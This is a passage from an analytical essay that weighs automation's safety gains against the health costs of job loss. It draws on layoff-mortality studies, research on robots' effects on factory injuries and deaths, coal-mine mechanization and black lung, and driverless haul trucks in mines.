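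Laid-off men might die at higher rates because firms dismiss their least healthy workers first. To address this, Sullivan and von Wachter controlled for past earnings, compared men within the same industry and the same firm, and left out anyone who died in the year of the layoff. They also compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms, because managers' choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison. Only about 30 percent of the men at the shrinking firms lost their jobs because of the layoffs, so they divided the difference in mortality by 0.3 and got an effect about the same size as before. The men who stayed did not seem to die at higher rates, which is some evidence against a large effect from fear of layoffs alone.

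Lower pay looks like the main way that job loss raises death rates. Men whose earnings were 10 percent higher had death rates about 5 percent lower, so the long-run earnings drop of 15 to 20 percent would predict a rise in deaths of 7.5 to 10 percent, or half to three-quarters of the long-run effect. Sullivan and von Wachter don't claim this proves that lower pay causes the deaths, because depression after a layoff could lower both a man's pay and his life expectancy.

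The results depend on who is in the sample. When the researchers kept only men who had earnings in every year from 1980 to 1986, the increase in deaths from 1987 on fell to between 7 and 9 percent. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, an earlier draft (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2007), had put the long-run effect at 15 to 20 percent. The researchers also warn that results from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when its steel industry was collapsing, may overstate the effect on a typical displaced worker.

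Even so, the effect is large next to the dangers of most jobs. The men who kept their jobs died at a rate of about 6.3 per 1,000 a year between 1987 and 2006. Raising that rate by 10 to 15 percent would add roughly 63 to 95 deaths per 100,000 men a year, two and a half to nearly four times the on-the-job death rate of American truck drivers. If the mine's drivers reacted as the Pennsylvania men did, the layoffs could cause more deaths than the driverless trucks prevented. Many of those deaths would come late in life, though, while a rollover can kill a 30-year-old driver.

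Sullivan and von Wachter value a loss of 1.5 years of life at about $100,000 by spreading a VSL of $5 million over a lifetime of about 75 years. At the $355,000 per life-year that follows from DOT's current VSL, a loss of 1.0 to 1.5 years comes to $355,000 to $533,000. Most of the loss lies decades ahead, and discounting it over 35 years at 3 percent reduces it to about $126,000 to $189,000, which is still comparable to the loss of earnings.

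Adding the two in full may count some harm twice. The total cost is

lost earnings + α × value of lost life

with α between 0 and 1. If a man dies sooner only because he has less money and so chooses to spend less on his health, the earnings loss already covers the harm and α is 0. If he dies sooner because of lost status or stress, α is 1. Sullivan and von Wachter think the truth is nearer 1, since people pay only a small part of their own medical costs.

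### Evidence from other countries

Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015), in *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, ran a similar test in the Netherlands, using firms that closed suddenly between 2003 and 2005. They also review research on plant closures by Eliason and Storrie in Sweden and by Browning and Heinesen in Denmark. According to Sullivan and von Wachter, Martikainen and colleagues found no such effect in Finland.

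| Place | Workers | Change in the risk of death after job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Men with long service | Up 50–100% at first, 10–15% after 20 years |
| Netherlands | Men aged 45–59 with at least five years' service | Up 86% in the first year, 34% over five years |
| Sweden | Men aged 25–64 | Up 44% over four years |
| Denmark | Men aged 20–60 with steady work | Up 84% in the first year, 36% over four years, 10% over 20 years |
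| Finland | Workers at firms that downsized or closed | No effect found |

Four of the five studies agree despite large differences in institutions. Dutch unemployment benefits replaced 70 percent of a worker's final wage for up to five years, so a sudden loss of income can't explain the early deaths there. Stress is a more plausible explanation, since the Dutch increase in deaths came partly from strokes, and the Swedish one from suicide and alcohol. Most of this evidence is about men, because Eliason and Storrie found no effect among Swedish women, and the Pennsylvania and Dutch samples had too few women with long, stable jobs to study.

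In the Dutch study, closing firms already had higher death rates in the four years before they closed. Without adjusting for this and other differences between firms, Bloemen and colleagues would have reported a 46 percent rise in mortality instead of 34 percent. Earlier research could not make that adjustment, so its estimates may be somewhat high. Part of the remaining effect came from smoking-related cancers, which usually take decades to develop, but the study covers only five years after the job loss. The adjustment may therefore have missed some difference in health between the two groups.

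More puzzling, the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only closures through bankruptcy. Workers at bankrupt firms rarely got severance pay, so they should have done worse if money were the main cause. The study included only 232 deaths among men who lost their jobs, and the bankruptcy result rests on fewer, so chance may explain it. Some effect in the first few years seems likely, but the estimates don't justify much confidence in an exact figure, or in applying one to a small mine decades later.

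In a Dutch study, men who lost their jobs were less likely to die from accidents and other external causes, excluding suicide, than men who kept theirs. Bloemen and colleagues suggest this is because the men who kept working were still exposed to accidents at work and on the way there.

### Why fewer people die in recessions

In the United States, death rates have often fallen when unemployment rose, the opposite of what we would expect if losing a job shortens lives. Ruhm's 2000 paper *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* compared states over time and found this pattern, with traffic deaths especially sensitive. *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, by Finkelstein and colleagues, compared parts of the country that the Great Recession hit more or less hard. It found that an increase in unemployment the size of that recession's cut the annual death rate by 2.3 percent, and that the effect lasted at least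 ten years. About three-quarters of the averted deaths were among older people, and cleaner air was an important reason for the decline.

Both findings can hold because displaced workers are a small part of the population. Suppose a recession displaces 2 percent of adults, who would normally account for only 1 percent of deaths because they are of working age. If their death rate rises by half, total deaths rise by 0.5 percent. A 2 or 3 percent fall in deaths among everyone else, including retirees who breathe cleaner air and encounter less traffic, would easily outweigh that rise. Sullivan and von Wachter add that a typical worker in a recession loses little lifetime income and gains some free time, while a displaced worker with long service loses a lot of income and soon returns to work for lower pay.

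The health gains in a recession come largely from reduced activity, such as less driving and less pollution. Automation need not reduce activity, since driverless trucks keep hauling ore, perhaps more of it than before. The displaced drivers would bear the harm of losing their jobs without those gains, so the recession studies are a poor reason to expect a health benefit from replacing workers with machines.

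### What pay leaves out

Losing a job makes people unhappier than the lost income alone can explain. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age men in Germany and found that unemployment itself lowered life satisfaction much more than the lost income did. A 2004 study by Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. People's satisfaction fell sharply when they became unemployed and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found work. An analyst who values the mine's layoffs by lost wages alone will miss a large part of the harm. However, the studies don't directly give a dollar figure for that harm, and some of the unhappiness probably overlaps with the stress that raises death rates.

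Job losses also harm workers' families. In *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2008), Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens used Canadian records to compare children whose fathers had similar incomes before some of the fathers lost their jobs when their firms closed. They report that the children of the displaced fathers earned about 9 percent less as adults than the other children. Children from the poorest families accounted for most of the effect.

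When laid-off drivers stop spending, shops and restaurants in their town also lose income. House prices may fall too, so a driver can lose some of his savings along with his wage. Moving away is harder than changing jobs. Hafstead and Williams report that only about 1.5 percent of Americans move to another state in a typical year, half the rate of the early 1990s. Some of the spending and workers a town loses go to other places, so the national total can be close to zero even when the town's is heavily negative.

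### When a machine ends the job

Nearly all of this evidence comes from closures and mass layoffs, and the losses from automation may be different. A truck driver whose mine runs out of ore can look for the same work at another mine, but his skill loses its value everywhere if driverless trucks spread through the industry. Braxton and Taska's 2023 paper *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* tests a version of this idea using the skills that employers ask for in online job advertisements. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Where jobs in a worker's old occupation had come to require new skills, workers without those skills moved to lower-paying occupations.

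Automation also tends to happen more gradually than a closure, which reduces the loss. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen and colleagues studied Dutch firms that made large investments in automation. Over five years, workers already at those firms lost on average a little under a tenth of one year's pay, mostly because some left and spent time without work. That average includes workers who stayed, so those who left lost far more. Older and longer-serving workers bore more of the loss.

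The speed of the change may therefore matter as much as its cause. If a fifth of the mine's drivers leave each year for their own reasons and the managers hire no replacements, about 33 of the original 100 remain after five years. Bringing in the trucks over those five years would cut layoffs by two-thirds. Part of the loss then falls on people who would otherwise have been hired as drivers.

Early evidence on AI in office work shows a similar pattern. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen relative to that of older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study from the same year by Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in any occupation. Neither study covers enough years to show whether AI leaves lasting losses like those in Pennsylvania,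 which took a decade or more to measure. Slower hiring can still do lasting harm. Research that Sullivan and von Wachter review in their 2007 draft found that downturns can lower young workers' pay for years.

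## Factories: what robots did to injuries and deaths

Factories offer the best record of how automation affects both safety and jobs. They have used a growing number of industrial robots to weld, paint, lift and pack since the early 1990s, so researchers can compare injuries, deaths and jobs in places that got many robots with those in places that got few.

### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

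No agency counts the robots in each American town. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body of the robot makers, reports how many robots each industry uses in each country. Economists turn these national figures into each area's robot exposure by assuming that local factories use as many robots per worker as their industry does nationally:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

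If car makers use 50 robots per 1,000 workers and other employers use none, a town with 20 percent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 10 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town with 2 percent has an exposure of 1. Researchers usually take the job shares from 1970 or 1990, before most of the robots arrived, so that the robots can't have changed them.

Comparing the two towns could mislead. Factories with bad accident records may buy robots because of the accidents, and a struggling local industry may buy robots and cut its safety budget in the same year. Most researchers deal with this by following Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose 2020 paper on robots and jobs used European robot adoption as an instrumental variable, meaning something linked to robot use in American towns but not otherwise connected with what happens there. If car makers in Italy and Sweden install many more robots, the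 likely reason is that robots for car making have become better or cheaper everywhere, and accidents in Michigan can't have caused it. The researchers use European adoption to predict each American area's exposure to robots, then check whether injuries fell faster where predicted exposure rose faster.

The method fails if something else hit the same towns at the same time. The obvious candidates are Chinese imports and the 2008 recession, so careful studies control for imports and check whether results hold without the recession years. The method also only compares areas with each other, so it would miss a gain that all areas share equally, such as robots making cars cheaper for everybody.

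### Fewer injuries, mostly milder ones

*Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to injury reports that OSHA collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. The reports come mainly from high-hazard industries and exclude mining. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers), there were about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, a 16 percent reduction. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 injuries, or 28 percent. Transport, retail and services, which use few industrial robots, had no clear change, as one would expect if robots caused the reductions.

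These are rates per worker still employed, so cutting staff does not by itself lower them. Gihleb and colleagues also checked whether injuries were already falling in the exposed areas before the robots came, and found that changes in injury rates between 1996 and 2001 had no relation to the robots that arrived after 2005. The estimate held when they controlled for Chinese imports and when they excluded the electronics industry, which had the most influence on the result. The likely mechanism is lighter work, since the share of jobs with heavy physical demands fell by about 6 percent for the same increase in exposure.

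Any comparison with lost jobs depends on how severe the prevented injuries were. Cases that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but among these, the cases that led to time off, the most serious group in the data, did not fall. Gihleb and colleagues suggest as a possible reason that employers may report days off unreliably, but separate government data for 1996 to 2010 show the same pattern. The robots seem to have prevented many strains and minor accidents but few of the injuries that keep people off work.

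Exposure also rose by much less than 1.34. The national average went from 1.34 to 1.71 robots per 1,000 workers between 2005 and 2011, which implies 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Gihleb and colleagues multiply this by the 153.5 million Americans who worked in 2011, get about 509,000 fewer injuries, and divide by seven years to reach 72,658 a year. Both steps look wrong, because the injury rate is already a yearly figure and only manufacturing, which employed about 12 million people, had a clear decline. Applying the manufacturing estimate to those 12 million gives roughly 58,000 fewer injuries a year by 2011, which is not far from 72,658 because the two mistakes nearly cancel out.

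### More deaths outside the factory

The same areas had more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that an increase in exposure of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers raised these deaths by 10.5 percent. People in those areas also reported about half a day more of poor mental health per month, a rise of 15 percent. Suicides did not clearly increase, though the suicide data covered only 542 counties.

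Some press reports gave the toll as 37.8 extra deaths per 100,000 people, a figure that appears in the paper. The paper compares this with an average of 390.6 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000, which cannot be a yearly rate, because drugs and alcohol killed roughly 20 Americans per 100,000 a year at the time. The paper's own average for suicide is 14.5. The units are probably mislabeled, but that kind of error doesn't affect percentages. A rise of 10.5 percent on a base of 20 is about 2 extra deaths per 100,000. For the actual increase in robots between 2005 and 2011, the rise would be about 3 percent, or somewhat under 2,000 deaths a year if the differences between areas carry over to the whole country.

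*Death by Robots* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) covers deaths from all causes over an earlier period, 1993 to 2007. It found that deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54 rose with exposure to robots. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers meant about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men in that age group and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, in proportions that varied with age and sex.

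Men aged 45 to 54 died at a rate of a little over 500 per 100,000, so eight more deaths per 100,000 is an increase of about 1.5 percent. But the country had about 22 million men and 22 million women in that age group in 2007, and robot numbers rose by about one per 1,000 workers over those years. If the estimate holds nationally, that is around 2,600 extra deaths a year by the end of the period. Injuries killed about 400 people in American manufacturing in 2007. Preventing all of those injury deaths would not have offset the extra deaths unless robots also prevented many deaths from long-term exposure to dust and fumes, which none of these studies measures.

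Lost work is the most plausible cause. *You have been terminated*, a paper on robots and taxation, reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. With about 60 percent of adults in work, 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 adults, so each robot eliminated roughly three to six jobs in the area where it arrived. Researchers have also found higher death rates among individual workers after layoffs, which fits the pattern. Area data can't identify who died, so the dead may include people who never worked in a factory but lived in a town that was losing factory jobs.

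O'Brien and colleagues found that automation raised suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men by less in states with more generous unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The states where automation did the most damage tended to have lower minimum wages or laws that weaken unions. States with different policies also differ in many other ways, so the evidence that policy was responsible is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

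Robots' contribution to the overdose epidemic is easy to overstate. Penn LDI describes a 12 percent increase in overdose deaths among working-age adults. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, an earlier version of the research, attributes 12 percent of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007 to automation, a much smaller number of deaths.

The evidence on disability conflicts. The earlier version attributed 12 percent of the rise in applications for federal disability insurance between 2000 and 2007 to automation, mostly applications that officials later refused. *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications* covers 2005 to 2019 and attributes about a third of the fall in applications to automation. Both could be right. People with bad backs may apply for benefits in the first years after a layoff, and later, fewer people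 may have bad backs because fewer did heavy work. Neither study tests that explanation.

Hospital admissions show an age split similar to the one in O'Brien and colleagues' data on deaths. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, studied admissions in 376 local labor markets from 1996 to 2010. A 10 percent increase in robots was associated with 2.4 percent fewer admissions for injury, and with 4.3 percent fewer admissions for alcohol, drugs and suicide attempts among people aged 18 to 24. Among people aged 45 to 54, admissions rose by 3.2 percent for opioid abuse and 1.7 percent for suicide attempts. Older factory workers have more to lose from a change of career, which may explain the split.

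### Germany and Norway

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States, and its workers seem to have suffered less from them. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people in Germany through yearly surveys from 1994 to 2016, measuring each person's exposure to robots by the industry they worked in at the start. This design improves on the American one because it compares the same person at different levels of exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the chance of reporting a disability by 5 percent and the chance of holding a physically very demanding job by 4 percent. Life satisfaction, job satisfaction and the psychological strain of work did not clearly change.

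Gihleb and colleagues favor an explanation based on research by Dauth and others, who found that robots in Germany did not cause disruptive layoffs. Manufacturing employment shrank because young people started their careers in services, while existing workers mostly kept a job and often retrained. If this explanation is right, the American deaths came from the way firms shed workers, and a country can adopt robots without such deaths. But nobody has run the American test on German data, because the German survey was too small to study deaths by cause. Abeliansky and Beulmann, who used similar German data with a different method, did find worse mental health where robots spread.

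Results from Norway are less encouraging. Unlike the other studies, *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) identifies the individual manufacturers that bought robots, using customs records of robot imports. It links these firms to their employees' doctor-certified sick leave and compares firms that had just installed a robot with firms that would do so at least five years later. Among workers who stayed throughout, sick leave rose by about 1.7 days a year, from an average of about 11. Blue-collar workers in routine jobs took around 5 more days.

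The causes varied by job. Blue-collar workers had more muscle and joint problems, and only engineers and technicians, who go inside the safety cages to install and repair the machines, had more injuries. Umblijs and Østbakken suggest that a robot can speed up the line for workers downstream and leave them with more repetitive tasks. Norway pays full wages to sick workers for up to a year, so people there can report a sore shoulder that an American might work through. That may be why Norway's figures rose while American injury counts fell. Injury statistics could therefore be missing harm that robots cause slowly.

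### Whether robots cause fatal accidents

Researchers disagree most about deaths on the job. Ang and colleagues found that robots made American work deadlier. Three other studies found that robots made work less deadly in China (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Robots as guardians*), Italy (Filomena and Principe, 2025, *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health*) and 18 European countries (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025, *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*).

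| Study | Place and years | Deaths covered | Effect of more robots on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues | 33 US states, 1996–2010 | All industries | Up 1.3% for 10% more robots |
| Luo and colleagues | Chinese cities, 2013–2019 | Official city totals | Down 0.013 per 1,000 people for one standard deviation; average 0.035 |
| Filomena and Principe | Italy, 2008–2018 | Workplace deaths | Down, mainly among men |
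| De Simone and colleagues | 18 European countries, 2011–2019 | Manufacturing | Down 0.066% for 10% more robots |

Ang and colleagues used the national census of fatal work injuries, one of the most complete sources of such data. They found that 10 percent more robots meant 0.9 percent fewer nonfatal injuries and 1.3 percent more deaths per full-time worker. They estimate that robots led to 634 more deaths between 1996 and 2010, or about 42 a year. They value the averted injuries at two to seven times as much as the added deaths.

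The figure of 42 needs the same correction as the injury count in Gihleb and colleagues' paper. Ang and colleagues estimate a change in the yearly death rate, so 634 is the number of extra deaths in 2010 alone, compared with a 2010 in which robots had stayed at their 1996 level, and 42 is the average yearly increase in that number. The correction leaves the ratio of deaths to injuries unchanged, but it makes the finding harder to believe as an effect of robots on factory floors, because all of American manufacturing had about 330 work deaths in 2010.

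Robots sometimes kill workers. In South Korea, 6 of the 203 workers who died in maintenance accidents in manufacturing between 2014 and 2018 were killed by robots, and in 2023 a robot at a vegetable packing plant there crushed a worker to death. Layne searched the census records for 1992 to 2017 and found 41 deaths involving robots, fewer than two a year. Ang and colleagues point out that Layne's keyword search missed some robot terms, such as "manipulator," but the true number would have to be hundreds of times higher to account for 634 deaths in a year.

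The causes of the extra deaths also suggest that many happened outside factories. Vehicles account for 372 of the 634, hand tools and similar equipment for 28, and machinery for almost none. Ang and colleagues suggest that the census may record some robot deaths under vehicles, since mobile industrial machines count as vehicles. A simpler possibility is that factory workers who lost their jobs became drivers, or that more productive factories put more trucks on the road. The state totals cover every industry, so they would include deaths from either change. If so, the deaths would result more from displacement than from accidents with robots.

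The estimate for deaths is also less stable than the one for nonfatal injuries. With controls only for the workforce's age, sex and race, it is less than half as large and not statistically significant. It becomes significant once the researchers also control for unemployment and the share of manufacturing jobs. It holds up when they leave out one state at a time or choose different European countries for the instrument, and deaths in exposed states were not already rising before 1996. Something probably raised deaths in those states, but the evidence that robots did so directly is weak.

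Li and Singleton looked for the same effect in OSHA's records of accident investigations, where serious accidents overall fell by about 15 percent for each additional robot per 1,000 workers between 2000 and 2007. Ang and colleagues report that Li and Singleton's estimate for deaths alone was positive but indistinguishable from zero, and object that OSHA's records undercount deaths. Employers also don't have to report most deaths on public roads to OSHA, and many of the extra deaths in the census may have occurred on roads. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem.

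In China, one standard deviation more exposure to robots cut deaths by more than a third of the average and accidents by about four-fifths. In a 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues attribute roughly two-thirds of the fall in serious accidents between 2013 and 2019, and over 70 percent of the fall in deaths, to robots. China's factories were far more dangerous to start with, and its stock of robots grew sixfold in those years, so a bigger effect than in America is plausible.

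Official Chinese accident figures are open to manipulation, since local officials look better when accidents fall. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with household injury surveys and with counts of searches related to injury compensation on Baidu, China's main search engine. Reported injuries and searches both fell where exposure to robots rose. False reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though neither source counts deaths. China also tightened its work safety law in 2014. If inspectors concentrated on the cities with the most heavy industry, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of the effect of inspections to robots.

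The European effect on deaths is tiny by comparison. A 10 percent increase in robots reduced deaths by 0.066 percent, which would avert about two deaths even if applied to all 3,286 fatal work accidents in the European Union in 2022. The same increase reduced injuries by 1.96 percent, about 30 times as much. De Simone and colleagues found gains only in high-tech industries, and the gains varied by country, as they explain in Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025). Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which have strong unions and protections, had the largest gains, and Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Sweden had smaller ones. In seven countries with weak unions and little support for the unemployed, including Poland, Hungary and Greece, robots made no measurable difference to safety.

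This might explain why robots did not reduce deaths in America, where unions are weak and unemployment benefits modest. But China has no independent unions, and robots there seem to have saved more lives than anywhere else. How dangerous the work was before robots may matter at least as much as workers' bargaining power.

The age of the machines may matter too. Ang and colleagues' data stop in 2010, and most of the other data come from later years, when robots had better sensors and factories had more experience with them. A comparable estimate of on-the-job deaths in the United States in the 2010s would be the most direct way to settle the question, but nobody has published one yet. There is fairly good evidence that robots make factories less deadly in countries outside the United States, and no good evidence that American factories became deadlier.

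### Safer jobs or fewer workers

Robots can lower a city's injuries by making jobs safer, by moving people into less dangerous jobs, or by putting them out of work. Only the last requires anyone to lose a livelihood, so the tradeoff between safety and jobs depends heavily on how much each one contributes.

Luo and colleagues separated the three with a method that economists normally use to study productivity. In simplified form, the change in a city's injuries per person is

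sum over jobs of (share of people in the job × change in its injury rate) + sum over jobs of (change in the share of people in the job × its injury rate)

where not working counts as a job with an injury rate of zero. Imagine a city of 1,000 people in which 300 work in factories, where 10 in 100 get hurt each year, and 700 work in shops, where 2 in 100 do. The city has 30 + 14 = 44 injuries a year. If robots cut the factory rate from 10 to 8 in 100, there are 6 fewer injuries and everyone keeps the same job. If 50 factory workers move to shops instead, there are 4 fewer, and if the 50 stop working altogether, there are 5 fewer.

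In the Chinese data, almost all of the reduction came from existing jobs becoming safer. Moves to safer jobs and out of work each contributed little. The gains were largest for older and less educated workers and for skilled production workers, with little effect on professionals or service workers. This is what one would expect if robots took over the factory tasks that involve the most heat, heavy loads and sharp objects. Filomena and Principe think the same thing happened in Italy, with firms moving workers to less demanding tasks.

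On this evidence, most of the safety gain from factory robots doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. A manager who installs a welding robot and keeps the welder to set up and inspect the work still gets most of the reduction in injuries. Gihleb and colleagues' result supports this indirectly, because their injury rates count only people still at work. The result weakens the claim that safer factories require layoffs, at least where a machine takes over part of a job.

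Firms don't buy robots only for safety, though. If the law required them to keep every worker, many robots would no longer pay for themselves, and some dangerous tasks would stay with people. So job losses and safety gains may occur together even though one doesn't cause the other. American data are consistent with that, since the same areas had fewer injuries and fewer jobs. Researchers disagree about how common the job losses are. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment across 17 countries, and the Social Europe article cites a recent meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found little or no overall effect on employment.

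Safer jobs are not necessarily healthier. In *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, Yuan and Wang (2026) used a national household survey and found that manufacturing workers in cities with more robots had worse physical and mental health. The harm was greater for workers with rural household registration, who have less access to public services, and smaller for those with health insurance. Luo and colleagues counted accidents, while Yuan and Wang measured general health, so a worker could be less likely to be injured but more likely to be anxious and worn out. Reljic, Guarascio and De Simone likewise warn in IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries* that robots can put workers under more pressure even where they make work physically safer.

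The Chinese result depends on robots that take over some of a worker's tasks. A welder can stay a welder after the robot arrives, because someone still has to position parts and check the seams. But a mine that automates its haul trucks eliminates the driving jobs along with the danger to the drivers.

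## Mines: fewer people underground and in truck cabs

American coal mines replaced workers with machines on a huge scale in the 1950s. In 1950, the United Mine Workers of America had agreed with the large coal companies not to resist machines in exchange for a share of the proceeds for its members (David, 2024, *Mechanization Agreement*). Coal was losing customers to oil, and the union's president, John L. Lewis, had decided that only mechanization could bring higher wages and better conditions, even though it would close the weaker mines and leave fewer miners at work.

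Pay for miners who kept their jobs rose from $14.75 a day in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*, a gain of more than a third after inflation. The companies also paid a royalty on every ton into a fund that provided pensions and medical care and opened ten hospitals in Appalachia. But the fund's income depended on how much coal the companies sold. When money ran short in 1960, the trustees withdrew health cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, so many displaced miners lost their medical care as well as their wages.

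### Fewer deaths, but not safer hours

The table uses the federal government's counts of miners and deaths for all American coal mines. The hours are estimated from the average number of days mines operated each year and an eight-hour shift.

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per 100,000 miners | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 483,000 | 643 | 1.15 | 133 | 0.9 |
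| 1960 | 190,000 | 325 | 0.75 | 171 | 1.1 |
| 1965 | 149,000 | 259 | 0.49 | 174 | 1.0 |
| 1968 | 134,000 | 311 | 0.56 | 231 | 1.3 |
| 1969 | 133,000 | 203 | 0.36 | 152 | 0.8 |

Between 1950 and 1969 yearly deaths fell by 68 percent and deaths per ton by 69 percent. Over the same years, an hour in a coal mine became hardly any safer, and a miner's chance of dying in a given year went up. The measures disagree because they divide the same deaths by different things:

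deaths per ton = deaths per hour × hours per ton

Between 1950 and 1969, the labor needed to mine a ton of coal fell by two-thirds, from about 1.26 hours to 0.42, which accounts for almost all of the fall in deaths per ton. Each miner's yearly risk rose because mines operated 226 days in 1969, up from 183 in 1950. Deaths per hour worked fell slightly, but safer methods underground may have contributed little to this, since surface mines, which are less dangerous, grew from about a quarter of output to more than a third.

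One bad year can also distort the trend in coal-mining deaths. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, a quarter of that year's deaths.

The total number of deaths matters most for a comparison with lost jobs. The industry had about 440 fewer deaths a year in 1969 than in 1950 and 350,000 fewer jobs, or one death averted each year for every 800 jobs lost. That is close to the ratio for logging today. Some of the job losses came from lower coal output rather than machines. Output fell by 22 percent in the 1950s, which would have ended about 109,000 of the 294,000 jobs lost by 1960 even if output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level. But cheaper coal from mechanized mines probably kept output from falling further.

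In December 1969 Congress passed a strict mine safety law that required regular inspections and raised penalties. By 1979 the industry employed 260,000 people, almost twice as many as in 1969, and 144 died that year, or 55 per 100,000 miners. Output per miner fell by about 30 percent over the decade, partly because safer methods took more labor. The job growth can't be credited to the law, because the oil crises had revived demand for coal. But mines evidently could become much safer without cutting jobs, which the machines of the 1950s and 1960s had not achieved on their own.

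### Dust and black lung

The accident figures also leave out the slower harm from the machines. Miners using the older method undercut the coal, drilled it, blasted it and loaded it, with pauses between the steps. A continuous mining machine tears coal from the seam with a rotating drum of steel bits and loads it in one operation. These machines produced almost none of America's underground coal in 1950 and about half of it by the end of the 1960s. They produce fine dust the whole time they run, a few steps from the operator, and each worker breathes the dust from many more tons of coal per shift.

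Coal dust causes black lung, an incurable scarring of the lungs that can take decades to appear. A federal survey in the early 1960s found signs of it in about one in ten working miners in Appalachia and almost one in five former miners there. The government has linked the disease to more than 76,000 deaths since 1968. Coal mine accidents killed about 4,000 people over roughly the same period.

Those 76,000 deaths can't all be attributed to mechanization. Many of the victims had spent years loading coal by hand, which was also dusty, and the machines exposed far fewer people to dust. Nobody measured dust systematically before the 1960s, so there is no reliable way to estimate how many cases the machines added or prevented.

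The dust from the machines was avoidable too. The 1969 law set the first federal dust limit, and mines responded with water sprays and stronger ventilation. Among miners with at least 25 years underground, the share with black lung fell from about a third in the early 1970s to around 5 percent in the late 1990s. It has since risen again, and in 2018 Blackley and colleagues found the disease in one in five such miners in central Appalachia. A likely reason is that powerful machines now cut thin seams along with the surrounding rock, which releases silica dust. Critics of MSHA say its current proposal would in practice loosen the limits on silica.

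### Who lost their jobs first

Hand loaders, who shoveled coal into cars and earned a set rate per ton, lost their jobs first. Ronald Lewis's *Black Coal Miners in America* (1987) documents that Black miners did a disproportionate share of this work, especially in southern Appalachia, and that companies tended to give the new machine jobs to white men. Black miners held more than a tenth of coal jobs in West Virginia in 1950 and only a few percent by 1970, when the industry was much smaller. The union had bargained for its members as a group, and the agreement did nothing to share the remaining jobs evenly among them. Many of the displaced families left for Detroit, Cleveland and other northern cities.

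### Taking the driver out of the truck

Driverless haul trucks are a better match for the open-pit mine with 100 drivers. The trucks can carry more than 200 tons, and the cab sits so high that the driver can't see much of the ground nearby. In 2017 and 2018, haul trucks were involved in 12 of the 55 deaths in American mines, according to the *Haul Truck Research Roadmap Report 2020* (2020) from NIOSH, the federal institute that researches workplace safety. About 38,000 people drove heavy trucks in US mines or in services supporting them. That implies about 16 deaths per 100,000 drivers a year, which is between the two rates used earlier, or one expected death in 64 years among the 100 drivers. The rate is rough because some of the dead were not drivers, and the 38,000 excludes some people at risk, such as visiting delivery drivers.

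Automation removes this risk in two ways. It should prevent some crashes, because 42 percent of 152 haul-truck deaths between 1995 and 2014 involved losing control of the truck, for example through speeding, drowsiness or backing over a drop. It also leaves nobody in the cab to be hurt when a truck still crashes, such as when an edge gives way under it.

A typical system tracks each driverless truck by satellite and sends it along a route on a digital map. A central computer reserves the stretch of road ahead so no other driverless truck can enter it. Radar and laser sensors scan for obstacles. Staffed vehicles, such as graders, water carts and pickups, carry equipment that reports their positions to the system and shows their drivers the driverless trucks' planned routes.

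The remaining danger falls on the people in those other vehicles and on anyone on foot. By 2020 NIOSH knew of numerous collisions involving the driverless systems but no deaths or injuries, and it warned that mixing them with staffed vehicles could create new risks. For example, at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia in 2014, a driverless truck hit a water cart at an intersection after turning across its path. The cart's driver, who had not realized that the truck was about to turn, escaped serious injury. A human truck driver might have slowed down on seeing the cart keep coming, or the two drivers could have spoken by radio.

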